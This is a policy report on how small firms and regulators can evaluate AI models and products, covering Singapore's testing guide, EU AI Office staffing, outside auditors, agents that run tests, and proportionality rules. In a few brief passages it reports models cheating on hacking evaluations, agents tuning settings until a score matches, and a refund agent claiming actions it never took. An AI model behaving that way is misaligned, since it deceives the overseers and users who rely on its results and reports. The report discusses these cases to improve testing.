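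Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on products built on other companies' models, at organisations from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Some relied on "vibe checks", trying a few prompts and judging whether the replies seemed right. Others collected plenty of test results and knew that the product gave bad answers, but didn't know what to change because they couldn't tell whether the fault lay in their instructions, the step that looks up documents, or the model.

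Large companies have similar trouble. In an earlier study of Microsoft teams, which van der Maden and colleagues summarise, manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort, and only 36.3% of teams had proper ways of evaluating their products.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the builders of 86 AI agents in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Of the builders, 74% relied mainly on people to check the agents' work. Three-quarters of teams did not use formal benchmarks, because few exist for their tasks and new ones are hard to make. These teams asked experts for feedback, or gave different versions to different users and compared the results. Most also kept their agents under close control, and 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

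Both samples mix start-ups with very large companies, and Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks and events linked to Berkeley. Neither study gives a reliable figure for small firms.

### Why a model's score says little about a product

Most public benchmarks test only the model, which gives teams a good reason to skip them. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions about medicines correctly when given the right leaflet. A firm uses it in a chatbot that answers only from a library of leaflets, and the chatbot's search step finds the right one 80% of the time. If the chatbot always fails when it has the wrong leaflet, it will answer about 76% of questions correctly (0.95 × 0.80). The model's 95% score doesn't account for the search errors.

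The model can also look less safe than the product. If a model complies with 30% of harmful requests but the firm's filter catches 90% of the bad replies, users get a bad reply to only 3% of harmful requests.

The same weakness also causes different harm in different products. The Singapore AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that makes things up. In general use, it might invent a historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, it might invent a refund policy, and an agent that handles refunds might send the wrong refund or claim to have sent one when it hadn't. The institute therefore advises evaluators to access the product as its users do, with its filters, tools and memory in place. For a system that writes medical notes, it recommends testing with summaries of clinicians' conversations with patients instead of multiple-choice questions.

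### Singapore's guide and its pilot

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It covers five risks: inaccurate or made-up answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts that trick a product into ignoring its rules. A company picks the risks that apply, sets a passing score, and tests the whole product. If the results are disappointing, it tests parts such as the search step or the filters to find the cause. Many of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed were missing this step.

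IMDA's guide doesn't set a single passing score, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. It lists ten public benchmarks that companies can use if they suit the product, though six were still in development in January 2026. The three accuracy benchmarks covered general facts about Singapore, general facts about South-East Asia, and Singaporean law. The guide lists none for bias or data leaks, since those tests depend on what decisions the product makes and which data it can access. A firm in Ohio with a medicine chatbot would find a clear procedure in the guide, but no benchmark of medical accuracy.

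The guide draws on the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), for which IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had AI products. The organisations included Changi Airport, Standard Chartered and Checkmate, a service that checks messages for scams. Testers used public benchmarks on five of the products, mostly to check for general problems such as offensive content. They used product-specific questions on nine, simulated unusual situations on ten, and tried to break seven by attacking them.

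Changi General Hospital's product summarises medical reports and recommends how to follow up each patient. The testing firm SoftServe checked the final recommendation. It also compared the facts the model extracted with a human expert's version, and ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see if they led to the right recommendation. If the recommendation was wrong, the hospital could tell whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guidelines. The AI Verify Foundation warns against standard measures of summary quality that weigh every fact equally. A colonoscopy summary that leaves out the number of polyps may be useless even if everything else is right.

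Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and most testers used only a few hundred test cases. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or making suitable test data. Martin Saerbeck of Aiquris, one of the testing firms, said that "running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part." He found it harder to know which tests to run and how to interpret them.

### A ten-person firm with a medical chatbot

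Suppose a ten-person firm runs a chatbot that answers the public's questions about symptoms and medicines. The chatbot is built on a large company's model and answers from the firm's own leaflets. One engineer has a week to test it, and a doctor advises the firm one day a week.

The engineer starts with Inspect Evals, which the London non-profit Generality Labs now maintains, according to UK AISI. It has several medical tests, including MedQA, which consists of questions from medical licensing exams, and HealthBench, which uses a model to grade conversations about health against criteria written by doctors. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python process, to see whether a model refuses too much.

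Each of these tests starts with a single command, which sends the questions directly to the model, bypassing the chatbot. To test her own product, the engineer has to write a small program that passes each question to the chatbot and returns its reply. The table gives rough times, assuming she needs a day to write it.

| Test | Time | What the firm learns |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, on the model alone | A few hours | Whether the model is too weak to consider |
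| HealthBench, 500 conversations, on the model and then the chatbot | Two days | Whether the firm's instructions and leaflets improve the answers |
| XSTest, on the chatbot | Half a day | Whether the chatbot refuses harmless requests |
| Ready-made Starter Kit tests, on the chatbot | A day | Whether it falls for common tricks or produces offensive content |
| The firm's own questions | 20 in the first week, 200 in about a month | Whether it gives safe answers to the people who use it |

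MedQA is the least useful to the firm. People who ask a chatbot about a rash don't give it four possible diagnoses to choose from, and the questions have been public for years, so they may be in the model's training data. HealthBench is more useful because the engineer can compare the model's score with the chatbot's. If the model alone meets 60% of the doctors' criteria and the chatbot meets 50%, something the firm added is making the answers worse. Each run of 500 conversations costs about $50 at the illustrative price, assuming 20,000 tokens per conversation, including grading.

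She can run the Starter Kit tests with Moonshot, Singapore's free testing tool. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains the steps. She enters one key for the chatbot and another for the model that marks the replies, then chooses how many prompts to send, and the tool returns a grade from A to E. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists ready-made tests for four risks, including data disclosure. But an A for data disclosure should reassure her very little, because the firm worries that one customer might see another's questions about antidepressants, and a public test can't contain those questions.

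The firm has to write the most important test itself, because no public test covers its leaflets, the brand names its customers use, or the emergency number it should give them. The doctor and the engineer could write 100 questions that the leaflets answer, 40 that they don't, to see whether the chatbot makes something up, and 60 in which someone describes an emergency without realising it is one. Writing all 200 with model answers would take the doctor about 33 hours at ten minutes each. That is more than four of her weekly visits, so she writes only 20 in the first week. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and France's evaluation institute both recommend starting small when resources are limited.

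If the chatbot gives the wrong dose for a child, the engineer needs to know why. She can check which leaflet the search step found, then give the chatbot the right one by hand and ask again. If the answer is now correct, she should fix the search. If it is still wrong, the fault is in the instructions or the model, and she can try the same question with a different model.

The firm also has to decide which scores are good enough. For ordinary questions, the Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests comparing the product with its previous version or with how well people do. For some failures, such as telling someone with chest pain to rest, it suggests tolerating none and fixing every case that turns up. Even if the chatbot handles all 60 emergencies correctly, it could be missing nearly 5% of such cases. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%, the firm would need it to handle about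 300 emergencies without a mistake, and rewordings of the same 60 wouldn't count as new ones.

Even specialists can get this arithmetic wrong. In an article in the pilot's report, a founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that happens 0.01% of the time. But 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000.

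The firm should keep its 200 questions and rerun them whenever the provider changes the model. Pan and colleagues found that new models can break working agents, and that some teams keep an old model running beside the new one for this reason.

### Whether the published tools are enough

There is a good argument that this firm already has what it needs. The software is free, and the week's computing costs a few hundred dollars at most. The model's developer is better placed to test for biological weapons, so the firm can concentrate on its own customers. IMDA has published a procedure for doing that, and participants in its pilot completed tests that looked useful in a few weeks. The firm still lacks the doctor's time, which no publisher can supply. The interviews also support this view. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a sensible response to products whose answers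 vary, and that researchers should help teams make these checks more systematic instead of inventing new frameworks.

The pilot may not show what smaller developers can do alone, because many participants were large organisations and all of them had help from a specialist testing firm. Even with that help, most had trouble with test data. Ten of the testers used their own proprietary platforms, which a small firm can't download. The informal checks that work for many teams are bad at finding rare faults. Someone who reads 50 replies has about a 60% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 100. That may not matter much when an employee reviews each reply, as happened with 12 of the pilot's 17 products, but nobody checks the chatbot's advice before a customer follows it.

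Published tools seem to be enough for a product whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, such as a tool that drafts emails for staff to edit. They don't seem to be enough for the medical chatbot, because public tests can rule out a bad model and catch some common faults, but the firm's decision to release depends mainly on questions the doctor has yet to write.

There is hardly any evidence on whether this kind of testing makes small firms' products safer. The interview studies describe what teams do, and a sample of teams with live products leaves out those that never launched. The pilot could have provided better evidence, but IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation chose not to see the test results. They learned which methods participants used and where participants struggled, but not how many faults the tests found or whether anyone fixed them.

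## Shared tools, pooled staff and outside evaluators

The chatbot firm needs more of its doctor's time, and the AI Office needs more people who have run tests themselves. Governments and researchers have proposed that offices and companies fill such gaps by sharing software, hiring or borrowing staff, testing models together, bringing in outside evaluators, or giving some of the work to AI agents.

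### Shared software

Apollo Research had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own software when it announced its switch to Inspect in November 2024. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives the arguments for and against the switch. Staff had found it painful to move their tests into whatever software a partner used, and they thought testing organisations should work together to solve common problems such as secure sandboxes. But moving the existing tests could take weeks and would introduce new bugs, and Apollo would have less say over the design. Unlike Inspect, Apollo's software also emphasised type safety, a style of programming that catches certain mistakes before a program runs.

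UK AISI says Apollo switched to Inspect for features that would have taken Apollo months to build, but Apollo wrote that its staff expected Inspect to gain those features later. They were convinced partly by Inspect's developers, who often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and built many requested features by the next morning.

METR is also an expert user of Inspect. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of its technical staff, told UK AISI that Inspect is "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. METR also contributes code to Inspect, which has had more than 240 contributors.

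Using Inspect can save an expert team months of programming. The care inspectorate wouldn't save that time, because it would never have written the software itself. It benefits only if Inspect lets it reach a result that it couldn't have reached otherwise, and experts' experience can't show whether it does. UK AISI reports that other government institutions use Inspect, but it doesn't name them or describe their results. Better evidence would be an office that had never tested a model, started with Inspect and made a decision based on the score.

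Novices may still benefit when experts use the same tool. If Apollo writes a new deception test in Inspect, a regulator's engineer who already knows Inspect can run it. Experts will also have found some bugs that she would miss. But everyone who uses the same faulty code gets the same wrong score, so a regulator still needs a team using different software to check borderline results.

Governments that want novices to benefit from shared tools could pay someone to answer novices' questions. Apollo's staff had quick access to Inspect's developers and knew what to ask. An engineer working alone may need someone to explain why the score fell when she changed the grading model. Explaining that takes more patience than building a feature overnight.

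### Hiring more people

The think tank Pour Demain wants the AI Office to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reported in May 2026. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' Czech news item *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), which put the existing team at 36. The 160 would not include the office's other staff. In autumn 2025, Transformer wrote that 160 might be too few even for the whole office.

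Growing from about 40 people to 160 by the end of 2030 would mean adding about 27 a year. The whole office grew by only about 20 between autumn 2025 and August 2026. On 31 July 2026, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which would be a big increase if all of them were new staff. But AP may have been describing people already in the safety unit, because 38 is very close to other counts of that unit.

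Other industries give a rough idea of how many people a regulator needs. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, counted the staff that American public bodies use to audit several industries and scaled the numbers to the American generative AI industry of 2024, which had revenues of about $25 billion.

| What the public body audits | Staff | Staff if scaled to the AI industry |
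|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Radio devices | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US may need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI, if its risks stay high and uncertain. Pour Demain's figure of 160 is at the low end of that range. The method is crude, as the nuclear figures show, and Stein and colleagues call their estimates rough. Their estimate for a single test is easier to apply. They assume that collecting evidence about one threat can take up to a dozen auditors. Testing one model for all four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice could then occupy 48 people at once, more than the AI Office's safety unit has.

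Paying for the extra staff would be fairly easy. At an illustrative €150,000 a year each, 120 more people would cost €18 million, or about 40% of the office's 2025 budget. Finding them is harder, partly because of the EU's rigid pay scales. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel recommends comparing public and private salaries for specialised technical jobs and raising the public ones to a competitive level.

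No government will match the leading AI companies' pay, but AISI's growth suggests that modestly higher pay could still help. AISI was also free of much of the usual bureaucracy. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that this let it act like a start-up within government. The AI Office would therefore have to hire faster as well as pay more.

The mix of skills matters as much as the number of people. In Dagens PS, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission against putting all of its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. Hiring more security engineers would be little help in judging a test for manipulation. Stein and colleagues found that specialists make up more than 70% of the FDA's audit teams, and they advise AI regulators to mix computer engineers, compliance specialists and experts in each field of risk.

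### Borrowing people

Secondments, which are temporary moves to another organisation, can supply skill without a permanent hire. In von Knebel's examples, Britain brings private-sector experts into government departments, Singapore also sends civil servants to work in companies, and a Canadian programme aims to bring 50 leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into the public service.

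This suits AI evaluation because much of the skill is unwritten, as it was with the Quebec laser. An engineer would probably learn elicitation faster by working beside someone who does it every week than from a checklist.

Borrowing staff from AI companies risks capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Someone on loan from a company knows where its tests are weak, but also expects to go back. Von Knebel found evidence on both sides. In some studies, companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, which suggests that leniency doesn't help regulators get industry jobs. But commissioners who later went to work in industry became more supportive of it during their last year in office.

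Von Knebel recommends that regulators wait at least two years before joining a company they oversaw, but adds that such rules can deter good applicants. The problem is worse in AI, because a researcher who left the AI Office would be barred from most of the best-known employers for at least two years, a long time to be away from the field.

State institutes and non-profit testers are safer sources of expertise than companies. The care inspectorate could send its engineer to AISI for six months. She would see how experienced evaluators decide that a model has done its best, and no company would have influence over her. But the inspectorate would have no engineer while she was away, and it might lose her if AISI offered her a job. AISI's staff would also have to spend time teaching her.

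Von Knebel warns that borrowed expertise can leave a regulator more dependent than before if the knowledge leaves with the expert. Visiting experts should work alongside permanent staff and leave behind something the staff can use, such as tests they can rerun. Regulatory sandboxes, where officials learn by supervising companies' trials, carry the same risk because officials may not retain what they learned once the programme ends. Each programme can cost six figures.

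### Testing together

The International Network's joint exercises were mainly about method, but its members could also share routine testing. Suppose 20 important models come out in a year. If each of the Network's ten members tested every model, they would run 200 evaluations. If two members tested each model and sent the others their logs, they would run 40 and still have a second team to catch mistakes. Members could also share a set of private questions, which would stay useful for longer than published ones.

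Some countries already cooperate in pairs. The British and Australian institutes have agreed to work together, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly, and Korea and Singapore ran each other's scenarios. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the EU had backed an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Finland and Norway lead the initiative, and 20 other countries have signed it.

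A member that relies on a partner's results can lose access to them suddenly, as happened when the White House ordered CAISI to stop publishing. According to Uuk's newsletter, Washington also opposes international regulation of AI. Members can protect themselves by focusing their shared work on models that anyone can download, because no government can withdraw copies that ten institutes already have. However, those models are some months behind the leading ones.

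Relying on a partner also creates a legal problem. A regulator that orders a company to change its model may have to defend a test it didn't run and answer lawyers' questions about every setting. It would need the logs and someone on its own staff who understands them.

The EU has also pooled expert advice. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities on subjects including evaluation methods. Members serve for two years. For a small country's authority with no engineers, advice from one of them could be more useful than any published guide. But 60 experts for 27 countries is only about two each, and they also have to advise the AI Office. The panel can help an authority choose a test or question a company's report, but it can't do the testing.

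### Free tests in exchange for accreditation

Governments could help small developers more directly. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) suggests that regulators offer companies free evaluations and a safety accreditation, which the companies could use to attract customers or pay less for insurance. Caputo was considering a future in which many more companies can build powerful models and regulators struggle to keep track of them. The offer would give those companies a reason to come forward.

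Caputo gives the idea only a sentence. In practice, the company that retrains an open model on chemistry papers, for example, could send its model to a state institute, which would run a private weapons test and report the result. The company would never see the questions, and the institute would learn about a model it might otherwise have missed.

The accreditation also gives companies a motive to test. Developers just behind the leaders seem to skip cheap safety tests partly because nobody rewards them for a good result. A hospital that buys only accredited models would give them that reward.

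If an institute tested 500 small companies a year at 75 hours each, a common amount of work in Singapore's pilot, the service would need 37,500 hours of work, or about 23 full-time staff. It could use fewer staff by running the same automated tests on every model, which Caputo also recommends, but it would then learn less about each company's product.

Accreditation could also mislead buyers. A model that passed a chemistry test may still give bad medical advice, and a buyer who sees only an official seal won't know what the institute tested. The institute could print the model version, the tests and the date on the certificate, and withdraw it when the company retrains the model. But a company that updates its model every month would then need a new certificate every month.

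Insurers may not offer a discount for some time, because they would first want years of records showing that accredited companies make fewer claims. Companies that expect to fail could also choose not to apply, so the scheme would mostly reach those that want to test their models but can't afford to. That would still be useful, but regulators would need their legal powers to reach the others.

### Public and private auditors

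Governments already rely on private auditors in many industries. Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American, for patterns in how public and private bodies divide the work. They split each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies do much of the work at every step. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body checks the auditors.

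Public bodies tended to do more when the possible harm was severe or poorly understood, when checking a company's claims was expensive, and when the evidence was sensitive. They also did more when an industry had only a few companies, since they can feasibly inspect six reactor operators but not every maker of garage-door openers.

For AI, this suggests splitting the work. Stein and colleagues would let private firms, overseen by a public body, run standard benchmarks and check a company's risk management and most of its security. Public bodies, or specialists they appoint, would handle tests that need deep access to a model or that could reveal how to misuse it. For example, a private firm could run the sweater questions for the care inspectorate, while a state institute would test whether a model with its filters off can help someone make a nerve agent.

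Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works well when the auditor suits the conditions of the industry, but they didn't measure whether any of these regimes works. Aviation shows why the assumption may not hold, because an agency can be formally in charge of every step and still depend on the company for its evidence. Stein and colleagues rank aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved, but von Knebel describes how Boeing won the right to certify much of its own work, and partly blames this for the failure to catch the fault in the 737 MAX.

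Private auditors have a conflict of interest, because the company that hires them can replace them the next year. Stein and colleagues cite *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit, while the true readings were usually higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

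AI evaluators face this pressure even when developers don't pay them. An organisation that wants to test a model before its release needs the developer's permission, and the developer might not invite it back after a harsh report. Apollo Research published its rules on conflicts of interest in November 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Written rules help, but the Gujarat auditors improved when someone other than the companies they audited chose them, paid them and checked their work.

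A regulator could copy that arrangement by picking the evaluator from an approved list, paying a fixed fee from a fund and having another team rerun a few tests. Stein and colleagues suggest paying for audits with a mix of public money and industry fees. Von Knebel's example of American drug review is a reason for caution about fees. Drug companies pay for much of the review of their own products, and approvals have become faster while more drugs have been withdrawn for safety reasons. A fee that doesn't depend on the result or the time taken should weaken the pressure for quick, favorable reviews.

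### Finding enough qualified evaluators

Few independent evaluators can assess the leading models. Christoph describes the pool as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. The Commission chose 20 organisations for a July 2026 workshop on evaluators, based largely on their record of testing such models, and experts from 19 attended. There may be others that didn't apply.

The workshop was about a system for scoring evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, the AI Office wants to score them on their qualifications and independence. They should know the relevant field of risk, know how to run evaluations, and be financially, managerially and operationally independent of the developer. Participants asked for clearer criteria for independence. The AI Office could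 use the scores immediately, since Mondaq reports that its first formal requests asked companies about their outside evaluations.

It makes sense to ask the best-known evaluators how evaluators should be graded, since they know the work better than anyone else. But some of them will probably be graded too, and they gain if the requirements keep newcomers out. Von Knebel points out that the three big American credit rating agencies successfully lobbied for an official designation that was hard for rivals to get, and that the resulting lack of competition contributed to the 2008 crisis. The AI Office could avoid shutting out newcomers by giving them a practical test, such as finding the planted faults in a broken evaluation, instead of counting their past contracts with big developers.

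Other proposals would increase the number of evaluators by creating demand for them. *Position Statement*, from the European think tank interface, recommended that the EU's Code require outside assessment by default, unless a company's four-week search turned up no qualified assessor. The think tank argues that this would give new organisations the certainty they need to enter the market. A developer with a deadline might not search very hard, though, so the AI Office would have to check whom the developer asked and on what terms.

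From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any American state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This will create demand for outside auditors. An annual audit is a good way to check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, and existing audit and security firms could learn to do much of that work. But annual audits are too infrequent to check the models well, since a company may release several between audits.

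Testing the models themselves would take relatively few people. If evaluators tested 20 models a year for four risks, and a dozen people spent a month on each risk in each model, the work would take 960 person-months, or 80 people working full-time. But AISI, CAISI, the AI Office and every large developer want to hire the same 80 people. Two years may be enough to train more evaluators, especially if governments pay for the training.

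More evaluators will also mean more mistakes. Even an experienced firm like Irregular was involved in the summer's incidents, and a new one could do worse. That is a reason to start newcomers on written questions and let them run hacking tests only after they have proved competent.

### AI agents that run the tests

An AI agent can already do much of the practical work of an evaluation. AISI's documentation for Inspect refers users of coding agents to a free plug-in that teaches an agent to monitor a running test, read the logs efficiently and analyse the results. The inspectorate's engineer could ask an agent to install the software, run the questions, sort the wrong answers by type and draft the report. An office with no engineer could do the same, so this is the first proposal that might let a complete beginner run a test.

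Agents could save the most time by reading logs. In the 2025 joint exercise, one model made 790 attempts at the hacking puzzles. If every attempt had 133 messages of 500 tokens each, an agent would need about 53 million tokens to read them all, which would cost about $260 at the illustrative price. A person who took 20 minutes over each attempt would need more than six weeks of full-time work.

The best evidence that agents can do demanding technical work comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), in which AI agents worked as safety researchers on small open models. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

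Agents are much worse at judging research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which of the two was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval for the model's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have been barely better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

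The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues' agents worked on failures they could measure, so they could try something, check the result and try again. Agents have no such measure for the quality of a research proposal. An evaluation includes both measurable tasks and matters of judgement. Agents should do well at getting the software to run and matching a published score, since both are measurable. Deciding whether the sweater questions are relevant to night nurses, or whether four refusals should count as failures, is more like choosing between proposals. This is an inference, since *TASTE* tests judgement of research plans and not of test results, but it is a reason for an office to leave those decisions to its staff.

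An agent given a measurable goal may also meet it in the wrong way. If the engineer tells it to get within 5 points of the published score, it may try one setting after another until the result happens to match, which could hide a real fault in the test. AISI found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and an agent has more chances to cheat when it runs a test than when it takes one. The engineer can guard against this by fixing the settings in advance and having the agent log every run, including discarded ones.

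She should also consider who made the agent. If she uses a company's model to test the same company's model, both may share a blind spot, and the company can easily answer a competitor who questions a good result. An agent from another developer is better, though that developer may be a rival with its own interest in the result. Reading a random sample of the logs herself would help with both problems.

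Agents also need limits on what they can access. The agent that runs a test normally works outside the sandbox, with the office's passwords and the office's account with the model provider. The engineer could give the agent a separate account with a spending cap and no access to the inspectorate's records about residents.

None of this shows whether an agent would help someone who has never run an evaluation, which is what matters most to an office without an engineer. To find out, twenty officials with no technical background could each use an agent to test the same model, and a specialist could do the same test by hand. If the officials' scores came within 5 points of the specialist's, the agents would have solved the problem of running the test. The number of officials who noticed the refusals would be more interesting.

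## Fitting evaluation duties to the size and risk of the developer

Free tests, borrowed staff and AI agents would help small organisations do more, and lawmakers can also reduce what they require of them. The EU lets small companies write shorter reports but expects them to run the same tests as everyone else, while California, New York and Illinois don't require them to run any.

A company of 30 people, ten of them engineers, might train a coding model and plan to let anyone download it. A model that finds bugs for programmers may also find them for criminals, so someone should check how well it can hack, but the company would rather spend the time on its next model.

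### What the EU's Code requires

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice covers only models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can comply with the Act without following the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but a small company would then have to persuade the AI Office that its own approach is good enough.

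Signatories to the Code promise evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed these three standards for the EU, along with portability. The Code's definition of rigour leaves out portability, which would matter to anyone hoping to reuse a company's test.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains how a company can show it meets each standard. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test. The coding company would need enough hacking tasks that luck doesn't decide the score, and it would have to keep those tasks out of its training data and read what the model did. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. The company would describe how its test computers differ from a real network, where staff may be watching for intruders. Reproducibility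 means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The company could ask outsiders to repeat the test, give the AI Office its code, or use public tools.

Published methods help most with reproducibility. If the company runs a public benchmark in Inspect and keeps the logs, it has done much of what reproducibility requires. The International Network's advice on tuning and sample size helps with internal validity. The company has to assess external validity mostly by itself, because nobody else knows who will use its model and for what.

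Elicitation is harder still. Signatories must use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the chapter defines as going beyond best practice, so a company could follow the Network's best-practice document fully and still fall short. Elicitation must also match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. If those people are experienced hackers, the 30-person company has to be about as good as they are at getting a model to hack. The preamble does accept a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, and a cheap public benchmark might sometimes do that.

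The company also needs outside evaluators with no financial or managerial ties to it. It can go without them if its model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether to release the model. Its report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This would improve on the three company reports Reed and colleagues examined, none of which gave a sample question.

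Small and mid-sized companies can put less detail in the report if their size makes that necessary, and they can have one board member oversee risk instead of a committee. They can also ask for help with finding evaluators or monitoring a released model. The AI Office "may provide support or resources", but it isn't obliged to. None of these allowances lowers the standard of the tests.

### The state laws

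The three American laws share two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. This is ten times the EU's figure. A large frontier developer has trained such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Californian law (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

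A smaller company that crosses 10²⁶ has far fewer duties. It must publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents. Companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them aren't frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York.

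The table compares the evaluation duties of different developers.

| Developer | EU Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a product on another company's model | None | None |
| Trains a model with less than 10²⁵ operations | Usually none | None |
| Small company, 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations | Full evaluations, with a shorter report | None |
| Small company, more than 10²⁶ operations | Full evaluations, with a shorter report | None, but must publish basic facts and report incidents |
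| More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Full evaluations | Must publish a framework and summaries of its risk assessments |

In Illinois, the framework duty and the annual audits begin in 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

Even large developers have a good deal of freedom under SB 53, which an analysis for the California Assembly described as "a very light-touch approach". The law has no equivalent of the Code's three standards, so a large developer can run a weak test as long as it follows its own framework and doesn't mislead anyone about the result.

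New York's original law would have covered more companies than the version signed in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original counted a company as large if it had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The March version dropped both provisions and adopted the revenue threshold. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and almost no sales could have counted as large under the original law, but it doesn't now, even if it trains one of the most capable models in the world.

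### The three-step test

EU law requires a regulator's measures to be proportionate, which limits the tests the AI Office can demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) work out what this means for evaluations in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work for the AI Office or the Joint Research Centre, and others for testing organisations such as METR and Irregular. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) notes that the article doesn't commit the AI Office, but the article is a good indication of how some of the Office's staff think.

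An evaluation has to be **suitable**, meaning it gives the regulator enough information about the risk to be worth running. Mougan and colleagues ask whether it is realistic, tied to the specific risk, scientifically rigorous, and sensitive enough to detect changes in a model's ability. A multiple-choice quiz on hacking terms isn't realistic, because breaking into a computer doesn't involve choosing between definitions. It also isn't sensitive if models already get 98% of the questions right.

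A required evaluation also has to be **necessary**. If another evaluation is at least as informative and less of a burden, the regulator should require that one instead. The burden includes the cost of building and running the test and any intrusion, such as exposing sensitive parts of the model or interrupting a service.

Finally, the burden of an evaluation must be proportionate to what it reveals. The regulator considers how dangerous the model seems, how the company plans to release it, and how large the company is. Constraints the company has imposed on itself count for less. For example, a company that has announced a release for next week can't object strongly that a six-week test won't fit its schedule.

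The article illustrates this with a graph of burden against effectiveness. Each curve is an evaluation method, and each point on a curve is one way of running it, such as with more tasks or better tools for the model. Points below a minimum level of effectiveness reveal too little to be suitable. Among the rest, a point is necessary if no other point is as effective for less burden. These points form a Pareto frontier, and balancing means choosing one of them.

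Publishing a test changes what a regulator can reasonably require. Suppose a coding company would need 30 engineer-weeks to build a realistic hacking test, and then someone releases an equally good one that takes 12 weeks to set up and run. The AI Office can no longer justify making the company build its own. But the company also has a weaker case for avoiding a realistic test, since running one now takes less than half the work.

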